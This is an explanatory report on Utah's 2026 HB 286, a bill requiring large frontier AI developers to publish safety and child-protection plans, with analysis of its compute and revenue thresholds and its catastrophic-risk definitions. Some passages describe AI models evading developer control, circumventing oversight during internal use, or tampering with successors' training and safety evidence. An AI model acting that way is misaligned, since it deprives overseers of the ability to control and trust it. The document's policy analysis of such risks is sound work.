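# Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act of 2026: What It Would Have Required

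## What HB 286 was and what became of it

HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, was a bill in the Utah Legislature's 2026 session. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, including risks to children, and to disclose summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a model. It would also have required them to report safety incidents to the state and barred them from punishing employees who raised concerns. A House committee approved the bill in January without a dissenting vote, but the House put it on hold in February, and it had not passed when the session ended on 6 March.

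HB 286 was a disclosure bill that would have required each company to write and publish its own safety plans. Utah would not have licensed AI models or set technical standards for them. According to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, the sponsor told a committee, "Just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe." The bill went a little further than that, since a company would also have had to comply with whatever plan it published.

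### Sponsors and supporters

Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman who entered the Utah House in January 2025, wrote and sponsored the bill. He had previously managed technology sales at Workday and Google. His best-known law, the Utah Digital Choice Act of 2025, requires social media services to let users take their data to a rival, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Michael McKell, also a Republican, was the Senate sponsor and would have carried the bill there if the House had passed it.

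The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, inspired Fiefia's bill. Raine's family alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The bill also addressed a separate concern, that an advanced model might help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode, promoted the bill from the start. Secure AI Project develops and lobbies for state and federal policies against severe harm from advanced AI. Encode, which describes itself as a youth voice on AI policy, had already fought attempts in Congress to suspend state AI laws. Staff of both groups praised the bill in its announcement, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. Secure AI Project's policy director, Scott Wisor,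 later helped Fiefia present the bill to the committee. The announcement credits "AI experts and child safety groups" with extensive input but names none of them, so it is unclear how much of the text either organization drafted.

In the survey cited in the same announcement, 90% of Utah voters favored requiring AI developers to adopt safety measures against critical risks and harm to children. The announcement presents this as 90% support for the bill itself. The survey also found that 71% worried more that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much. Both results concern the general idea of regulation and were released by people promoting the bill, so they are weak evidence of what voters thought of the bill's text.

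### Foundation models, frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT. It learns from a very broad body of text, code or images, and people then adapt it to many kinds of work. Many older systems instead learned one job, such as filtering spam, from data that engineers had collected for that job. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines a foundation model by the breadth of its training data, its design for general output, and its adaptability to a wide range of tasks.

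That definition takes in a great many models, most of them nowhere near the most powerful. To separate out the top tier, the bill used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training is the process of adjusting a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. For a simple language model, a common rule of thumb gives the compute as

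C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, comes out at roughly 10^26 operations. That is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and it is the line the bill drew: a frontier model is a foundation model trained with at least that much compute, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that refine a model's behavior) as well as the original run.

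A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 such chips would need about four months. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost around $140 million.

Lawmakers care about a model's capability, but capability is hard to define in a law and harder to measure before the model exists. Training compute is a workable stand-in because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. A developer can count compute, and has to budget for it, before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Training above a threshold that high is also so expensive that the law leaves out small companies and nearly all academic researchers.

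A fixed threshold for operations is an imperfect stand-in for a model's ability. Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year, so the threshold will miss some capable models. Cheaper chips let more developers cross it, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. HB 286 partly dealt with the second problem by reserving most of its duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

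### The laws that did pass

Three other states have enacted laws of the same kind, and they are the natural comparison for each of the bill's provisions.

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects certain employees who disclose dangers. Much of HB 286's language on catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53.

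PYMNTS noted that the Utah bill was similar to New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The RAISE Act requires developers to disclose their risk assessments and plans for reducing the risks. New York amended the act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The most recent state law aimed at developers of frontier models is Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, four months after the Utah session closed.

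### Structure and versions

HB 286 would have added a two-part chapter to Title 13 of the Utah Code, which deals with commerce. Part 1, on transparency and child protection, contained the definitions, the civil penalties and nearly all the duties: the public safety plan for catastrophic risks, the child protection plan for chatbots, the risk summaries before release, the ban on misleading statements and the reports to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Part 2, on whistleblowers, would have protected employees who raised safety concerns with the Office or inside the company, and let them sue an employer that retaliated. The bill would have taken effect on 6 May 2026.

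The bill has two nearly identical versions. The House introduced the original version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) in January, and a committee replaced it a week later with the only substitute. The substitute added McKell as the Senate sponsor, whose name the original had left blank. It also added a section creating a restricted account to receive penalty money and pay for enforcement, renumbered the section that followed, and corrected two references to Part 1 in the whistleblower provisions that had used the wrong title.

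The first substitute changed no duty, definition, threshold or maximum penalty in the original bill, but its estimated cost was lower. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) put the ongoing cost to the state's General Fund at $208,000 a year, while the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) put it at $105,000. Both estimated a one-time cost of $54,800. The revision left a mistake in the heading of Part 1's last section, which refers to the "transfer of frontier developer obligations". This suggests a rule for what happens when a company sells a model or changes hands, but the section contains no such rule.

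### The legislative record

The House introduced HB 286 on 20 January 2026, a day after the numbered text became public, according to the action list on PRIA's legislation tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*. On 26 January the bill went to the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee, whose ten members included Fiefia.

The committee heard the bill the next day. Fiefia presented it with Wisor and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for AI regulation. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list seven members of the public in favor, including the heads of Utah Parents United, the Digital Childhood Institute and Smartphone Free Childhood US. Two spoke against: May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and Andrew Wood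 of TechNet, a technology industry association. A tenth speaker, a resident named Seth Stewart, took no recorded position. Judging by who spoke, people came mainly because of the bill's child protection provisions.

The committee then voted 8 to 0 to adopt the first substitute and 8 to 0 to recommend it to the full House. Representatives Colin Jack and Verona Mauga missed both votes, although they had been present to approve the previous meeting's minutes. The committee's report to the Speaker of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) gives the same count, 8-0-2.

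On 5 February the bill reached third reading, the stage at which the Utah House debates a bill and votes on it. Fiefia told members about Adam Raine. Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, as UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported. Circling holds a bill in its place on the calendar until the House agrees to take it up again. The House never did, so the full chamber never voted on HB 286. PRIA lists the circling among its roll calls, with a tally of 0 to 0, and the Better Utah Institute's tracker labels 5 February "House Floor Vote", but both entries refer to the hold.

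UPR places the White House's intervention a few days before Snider's motion, but the White House's memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is dated 12 February, a week after the motion. The memo therefore cannot have caused the hold, though it may well have kept the bill on hold. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters later that month that the House would continue studying the proposal, Cabrera reported, but he gave no date for a vote.

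On 3 March the House sent the bill from its calendar back to the Rules Committee. On 6 March, as the session closed, the clerk struck the enacting clause ("Be it enacted by the Legislature of the state of Utah"), without which a bill cannot become law. BillTrack50's final entry for the bill lists it in the House file for bills not passed.

The House never sent HB 286 to the Senate, though Broadband Breakfast wrote in November 2026 that the bill died there. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported in March that it never came to a vote. It did not get a floor vote, but a committee voted on it. Broadband Breakfast may have confused it with HB 438, Fiefia's other AI bill that year, which dealt with companion chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February. The Senate rejected it by 12 votes to 15 on 5 March,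 the day before HB 286 expired, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*.

Neither defeat seems to have hurt Fiefia with voters. On 23 June he beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary for Senate District 18, with 69.5 percent of the vote. In November he won the seat with about 55 percent to 45 for the Democrat, A. Dane Anderson, in the preliminary count that KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol* reported. He is the first Tongan-American elected to the Utah Senate; his parents immigrated from Tonga in the 1970s.

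## Which companies and chatbots it covered

Under HB 286, a company that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations would have been a frontier developer and had a few duties. If it and its affiliates also had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year, it would have been a large frontier developer and had most of the duties. The duties concerning children would have applied only if a large frontier developer also ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

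### The compute test

The threshold applies to each model separately. A company that trained ten models with 5 × 10^25 operations each would have used five times the threshold in total without becoming a frontier developer.

In the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, the six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each training token and four more to work out how the weight should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

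6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model. A model with 1 trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Training it on 20 trillion would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

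N in the formula is the number of active weights, because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and the number of operations depends on that fraction. Kimi K3, the largest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but activates only 104 billion per token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. It would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 used. Anyone who used the total of 2.8 trillion instead would get 6 trillion tokens and wrongly conclude that the bill almost certainly covered the model.

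Later training would also have counted toward the threshold. For example, a model first trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have been below it, but another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would have brought the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Its developer would have become a frontier developer partway through the reinforcement learning. A company with models near the threshold would therefore have had to keep a running total for each of them after release.

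It is less clear whether a model's total includes the operations another model performed to produce its training data. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model. The definition covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and the most natural reading excludes Kimi's operations from Inkling's total.

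The bill was unclear about when a company would have become a frontier developer. Its definition included a person who had "initiated the use of" enough computing power to train a frontier model, which suggests that the status would have begun when a large training run began. But the bill defined a frontier model as one that "was trained" with 10^26 operations, and a half-finished model does not yet fit that definition. The drafters presumably meant to cover a company that started a run large enough to reach the threshold, though they included no test of what the company planned. The bill also had no provision for losing the status, so a company that had crossed the threshold once would have stayed a frontier developer even if it never trained a large model again.

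### The revenue test

An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a parent with it. The revenue test would have included all of an affiliate's revenue, so Google's advertising sales would have counted for its AI laboratory.

The bill does not define control, which matters for companies with rich investors. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot. An investment alone would not have made them affiliates, but if Alibaba had held a controlling stake, its entire revenue would have been added to Moonshot's.

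AI companies usually publicize a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. HB 286 would have used revenue from the previous calendar year, which can be very different for a fast-growing company. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Epoch AI cites a company projection of $4.5 billion for the full year. If a smaller company's run rate grew just as fast, from $100 million in January to $900 million in December, it would take in about $360 million over the year, assuming steady growth. It would have been exempt from the main duties for the whole of the following year, while its sales headed into the billions.

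Accounting methods could also have determined whether the bill covered a company with revenue near $500 million, since it refers to "annual revenue" without specifying gross or net. You and Bye point out that when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own share of the sale while Anthropic books the full price. Both companies are so far above $500 million that this difference wouldn't affect whether they were covered.

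### The chatbot test

A covered chatbot is a service that uses a foundation model to generate humanlike responses in conversations with ordinary people. It must also have at least a million monthly active users, and minors (anyone under 18) must be foreseeably likely to use it.

A general assistant that teenagers use for homework easily meets this description, but a tool for radiologists probably does not, no matter how many radiologists use it. For chatbots between these two, coverage would have depended largely on what the company could have foreseen, so terms of service that restricted a chatbot to adults would not have been enough on their own to exclude it.

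The million-user threshold could have caused more trouble. The bill sets no averaging period for a service whose user count moves above and below a million. It also has no rule for whether a company with a chatbot inside a larger app should count everyone who opens the app or only those who talk to the chatbot. Counting only the chatbot's users seems closer to the purpose of the test.

### Which duties fell on which companies

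| Duty | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer with a covered chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic or child safety risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not punish or silence employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a public safety plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
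| Report safety incidents to the Office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the Office regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for employees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a child protection plan | No | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of child safety assessments before putting a new or substantially modified model in the chatbot | No | No | Yes |

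Smaller frontier developers would have had only the two duties in the top rows, and the bill's civil penalties did not apply to them.

### The companies that passed both main tests

Five American companies would very probably have counted as large frontier developers in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. No Chinese developer clearly passed both tests.

For each developer, the table below uses the highest estimate in either Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models or its mid-2025 list of the largest training runs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

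| Developer | Highest estimate of training compute | Passed $500 million in revenue? | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Yes | Very probably |
| OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | Yes | Very probably |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | Yes | Very probably |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Yes | Very probably |
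| ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) | Yes | Not on these estimates |
| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 (Qwen3-Max) | Yes | Not on these estimates |
| Zhipu AI | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | 4.2 × 10^24 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | No | No |

Three of the five American companies are below the line in the table, for two reasons. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch has no figure for many of their recent models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training runs also keep growing, and Epoch estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to GPT-5 a year later would use about 3.3 × 10^26 operations. The estimates are also rough. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and GPT-5 would cross the line if the true figure were a little over 50% higher. Even for xAI's Grok 3, about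 which more is known, Epoch's figures range from 3.5 to 4.6 × 10^26.

The American companies would clearly have met the revenue test. OpenAI's revenue run rate was $13 billion in August 2025 and above $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. xAI's own run rate was below $1 billion, but the test would also have counted SpaceX's sales from rockets and satellite internet.

Among Chinese developers, the specialist AI companies fall short of the revenue threshold. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Zhipu's latest annual revenue was 724 million yuan, or $104.8 million. Moonshot's financial advisor said only that its annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million. DeepSeek's revenue is harder to determine, but its V4 Pro model activates 49 billion weights per token and would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold.

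Conglomerates such as Alibaba and ByteDance far exceed the revenue threshold, and would have been exempt only while their models stayed below 10^26 operations. Even if only AI revenue counted, at least one Chinese company would have passed the revenue test. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, which would be about $10 billion a year based on You and Bye's August figures.

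### Hard cases

HB 286 would almost certainly not have covered Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters and the sort of product many parents worry about most. Its audience is large and young enough, but the bill's child protection duties applied only to large frontier developers. That excludes a companion service with modest revenue and no model of its own trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, dealt with companion chatbots directly.

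A company that built a popular chatbot on a model licensed from OpenAI, and trained no model of its own, would not have been a frontier developer, however high its revenue. The Decoder reports that Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, and two other AI companies, ElevenLabs and Cognition, have each passed $500 million in revenue, but the bill would have covered them only if they had also trained a model above the threshold. OpenAI would not have had to include the licensee's chatbot in its child protection plan, because the bill defines child safety risk by reference to chatbots that the developer itself operates. Neither company would therefore have needed a child protection plan covering that chatbot. OpenAI would still have owed its duties on catastrophic risk, since supplying a model to another company counts as deploying it.

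The bill's definitions are harder to apply to fine-tuned models. Cursor, which makes coding software, helped build its Composer 2 agent with Kimi, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and modify its weights. Kimi is probably below the compute threshold. If it had been above, Cursor's modified version would also have been a frontier model, because that definition includes the compute used in the original training run. Cursor would not necessarily have been a frontier developer, though, because that term covers "a person who has used" at least 10^26 operations, and Cursor would have used only the small amount that went into its own changes.

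A state lawyer could have argued for a broader reading, because the same definition also includes "computing used for the original training run" without specifying whose computing. If that meant anyone's, a student who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a laptop would have become a frontier developer. The narrower reading makes much more sense, but the bill could have removed the doubt with a few words specifying whose computing counted.

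The bill exempts an accredited college or university "to the extent" that it develops or uses frontier models exclusively for academic research. Few universities could pay for such a model, but the exemption still matters because a university with hospitals can easily take in more than $500 million a year. A university that trained a frontier model for research and then sold access to it would have lost the exemption for the commercial work. Epoch lists Tsinghua University as a co-developer of several of Zhipu's GLM models, and a joint project of that kind would have had trouble qualifying for the exemption if it crossed the compute threshold. The bill does not exempt independent nonprofit or government laboratories.

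The compute test would have decided which companies were covered, but the child protection provisions would then have applied to every foundation (general-purpose) model in a covered company's chatbot, whatever its size. Developers often put cheaper, faster models in their chatbots alongside their best ones. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, but they would still have been subject to these provisions when OpenAI used them in ChatGPT. A company as large as Alibaba could have offered a chatbot to millions of American teenagers without any of these duties, provided that it never trained a model above the threshold.

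### No limit to Utah

HB 286 does not require a developer to have an office in Utah, release its model there or have any users in the state. The $500 million is worldwide revenue, and the million monthly users could live anywhere. TechBuzz News (2026) described the bill as being about the largest AI companies "operating in Utah", a limit that does not appear in the text.

This would have made little difference for the published documents, since anyone can read a safety plan on a company's website. But read literally, the bill would also have required a company to report to Utah when its chatbot harmed a child in Ohio or France, so a small state office would have received incident reports from around the world.

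In practice, the bill would have reached fewer companies than its wording suggested. A Utah court can fine a company only if it has jurisdiction over it. Selling subscriptions to Utah residents would probably have been enough to establish jurisdiction, but establishing it over a foreign developer that only put its model's weights online would have been harder. The bill also didn't explicitly limit itself to Utah. Courts often presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders unless the legislature clearly says otherwise, so a judge might have read that limit into the bill.

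New York's RAISE Act does have an express territorial limit. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm notes that California's SB 53 has no express limit and so may apply outside the state. A limit like New York's excludes very few models, because any widely available model operates in every state, but it clearly connects the law to the state that passed it.

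### How the thresholds compare with the enacted laws

The thresholds are essentially the same in all four states. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, according to Kumayama, Levi and colleagues in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. Illinois uses the same two figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to the revenue test in its March 2026 amendment, as described in Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

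Utah's bill used "at least" where the others use "more than", which would have mattered only to a company exactly at a threshold. A company that qualified in California would also have qualified in Utah.

New York also exempts accredited universities and its state-backed Empire AI consortium, while California has no academic exemption. Utah's bill differed most in including a "covered chatbot" category, which the other three laws lack because they deal only with catastrophic risk.

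HB 286 also would not have created a public list of the companies that met its tests. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a statement with the state, which publishes their names. Under HB 286, each company would have decided for itself whether it qualified, and outsiders would have had to rely on estimates like those above.

### Are compute and revenue the right tests?

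A compute threshold assumes that more compute means more capable AI, and this seems to hold up well for whole companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, including many Chinese ones. It concludes that they can probably narrow the capability gap, but not close it, by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models. If so, a compute threshold will usually pick out the companies that the catastrophic risk provisions were written for.

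The training-compute threshold works much less well for individual models. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score, and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 both score 139. R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute. Of the two, HB 286 would have treated only Grok 3 as a frontier model. Part of the explanation for the equal scores is that R1 is a reasoning model, which uses extra compute when it answers a question, and the threshold counts only training compute.

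Kimi K3 is a more pressing example. In July 2026 it became the first open model to beat every closed one on a blind coding benchmark, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and Moonshot then released its weights. Even if Moonshot had used 50 trillion training tokens, the initial training would have taken only about 3 × 10^25 operations, and the later stages would have needed more than twice as many to reach the threshold. HB 286 would therefore probably have required nothing of Moonshot. A coding benchmark doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but a law on catastrophic risk should surely take into account a model near the frontier that anyone can download.

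The opposite problem, a fixed threshold that covers too many models, would have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. HB 286 would have set the threshold in statute, so only the Legislature could have changed it, though the Office could have recommended a change in its annual report.

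The revenue test would have limited the number of companies covered and spared startups from paying for lawyers and outside evaluators before they had much income. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since thieves can steal a model's weights whether or not it has customers. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, so it could presumably afford to write a safety plan. Under the bill, a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could have trained the most powerful model in the world and been required only to make honest statements and treat its employees fairly.

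Both tests work least well for protecting children. Whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself depends little on how many operations went into training it or what the company's affiliates earned last year. The number of young people who talk to it matters far more. HB 286 did count users, but only for companies that had already met the other two tests. Applying the child protection duties to every chatbot with a million users would have suited their purpose better, but it would also have covered much smaller companies.

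## The public safety plan for catastrophic risks

The bill would have required a large frontier developer to describe in its public safety plan how it assessed and reduced catastrophic risks. No state official would have had to approve the plan, but the bill defined the risks the plan had to cover.

### Catastrophic loss and catastrophic risk

Under the bill, a loss is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property losses, including damage, exceed $1 billion. Deaths and injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency would probably count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares would not. If a cyberattack did $200 million of damage to a bank's systems and the bank's market value then fell by $5 billion, the loss under the bill would be $200 million.

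A catastrophic risk exists when a developer could foresee a material chance that building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will play a material part in causing such a loss. The loss has to occur in a single incident, and the model has to contribute in one of three ways:

1. by helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
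3. by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition sets no probability threshold, so each developer would have had to decide whether, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a loss was material. The bill also doesn't define an incident. If an AI agent stole $1,000 from each of two million people, a state lawyer and the developer could disagree about whether that was one $2 billion incident or two million small ones.

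The bill excludes risks from information already available in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. Under the bill, a model that reproduces a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk, but one that assembles scattered facts into working instructions might, because nobody has published the facts in that form. The bill also excludes lawful federal government activity, which would cover most military use. The last exclusion, for harm that a model causes in combination with other software without materially contributing to it, adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

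California and Illinois use the same casualty and damage figures as HB 286 and nearly the same three routes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the weapons route in the enacted laws requires "expert-level assistance". HB 286 required only "assistance", so help at the level of a competent student would have counted if it made a material difference.

Suppose two biology graduates use a frontier model to produce a pathogen. Whenever a step fails, the model works out why and suggests a fix that no book or website contains. They release the pathogen in a train station, and 70 people fall seriously ill. This case would have fallen within the bill's definition of catastrophic risk because the model helped to create a biological weapon, the information was not otherwise available, and a single incident injured more than 50 people. A developer that could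 foresee such an attack would have had to address the risk in its plan.

Suppose a criminal gang uses the same model to write malicious software and attack a payments company. Its members direct the model throughout and approve each stage of the attack, which does $3 billion of damage. The definition would not cover this, because people supervised the cyberattack, and the model neither helped make one of the listed weapons nor escaped anyone's control. The definition would have covered the risk if the gang had given the model a target and left it to work alone.

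So the bill would have counted a model's help to weapon makers but not its help to human hackers. That is hard to justify now that models are so useful for hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

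### From voluntary promises to legal duties

A large frontier developer would have had to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan. The company would have had to post the plan on its website, implement it by setting up the tests, staff and systems it described, and comply with it by following it in each later decision.

Most of the companies the bill would have covered already had a safety framework of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke them risked little more than bad publicity. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report of a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation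 results.

If xAI had made that promise in a public safety plan, breaking it would have violated the law and exposed the company to a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's law works the same way. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it doesn't specify what standards or methods a company must adopt, but the company must follow whatever it has written down.

Making a safety plan legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had completed safety tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months. If the law had required Anthropic to follow its policy, the three-day delay would have been a violation, even if a lawsuit was unlikely. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to replace the fixed interval with a vaguer term such as "regularly".

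Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to California's law by keeping their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, and its Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. Both companies would presumably have used their compliance documents in Utah too.

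A state lawyer might have argued that the voluntary documents were also public safety plans, since the bill defines a plan by its content, as a "documented technical and organizational protocol" for catastrophic risks. The company could have replied that it had to comply with only one plan and had chosen which one, and the bill doesn't settle which argument is right.

### What the plan had to contain

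The plan would have had to describe "in detail" how the developer handled ten matters. Four concern testing a model and acting on the results: setting capability thresholds, applying mitigations, reviewing both before important decisions, and using third parties to assess the risks and mitigations. Two concern the risks of model weight theft and of the company's own use of its models. The other four concern running the plan itself.

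**Testing models.** A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk and would need new safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree, or similar training, make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. HB 286 expressly allowed several tiers of thresholds like these.

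Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, is partly numerical. A model meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

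It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached "critical" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI calls a capability "critical" if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and "high" if it could amplify existing routes.

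Mitigations are the safeguards a company applies once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, for example, uses automated filters that block help with weapons, and it rewards outsiders who find ways around them. The plan would have had to explain how the company reviewed the adequacy of such safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or to use it "extensively" internally.

HB 286 would also have required the plan to cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Employees often use a new model before the public does, and a company may use it for its own research. Anthropic warns in its policy that a model used this way could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Every three months, the company would have had to send the Office a summary of its assessments of the risks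 from internal use.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches the company's critical level for AI research, Google may put it to "high-risk" internal use only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. For models that people could misuse, such as to build weapons, Google requires the equivalent judgment only before external release. HB 286 did not distinguish between these two kinds of risk, so Google might also have had to describe a review of misuse risk before internal use.

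The bill did not define "extensive use," which left unclear when such use would begin. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use.

**Securing weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The plan would have had to describe how the company protected unreleased weights from employees as well as outside hackers. For example, Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to give staff only temporary access to weights, require a colleague to approve that access, and use files of fake weights to help detect intruders.

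Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability. The company would have found it very hard to break this commitment, because the framework also lets it proceed with less security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance when it matches what other developers give similar models.

Each company's plan would have had to explain how the company incorporated national and international standards and industry best practices, and how it identified and responded to critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights. It would also have had to describe the internal governance practices that ensured staff carried out the plan. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant decisions about models and receives reports of noncompliance. Each company would also have had to explain when it revisited its plan and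 how it decided whether a modified model needed new published risk summaries.

### Changing the plan

A company that materially changed its plan would have had 30 days from the change to publish the new version and a justification, so the public might have learned of the change too late to object. For example, a company could have relaxed a threshold on 1 June, released a model that exceeded the old threshold on 10 June, and published the new plan on 1 July. However, it would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments before the release, which might have revealed the change sooner.

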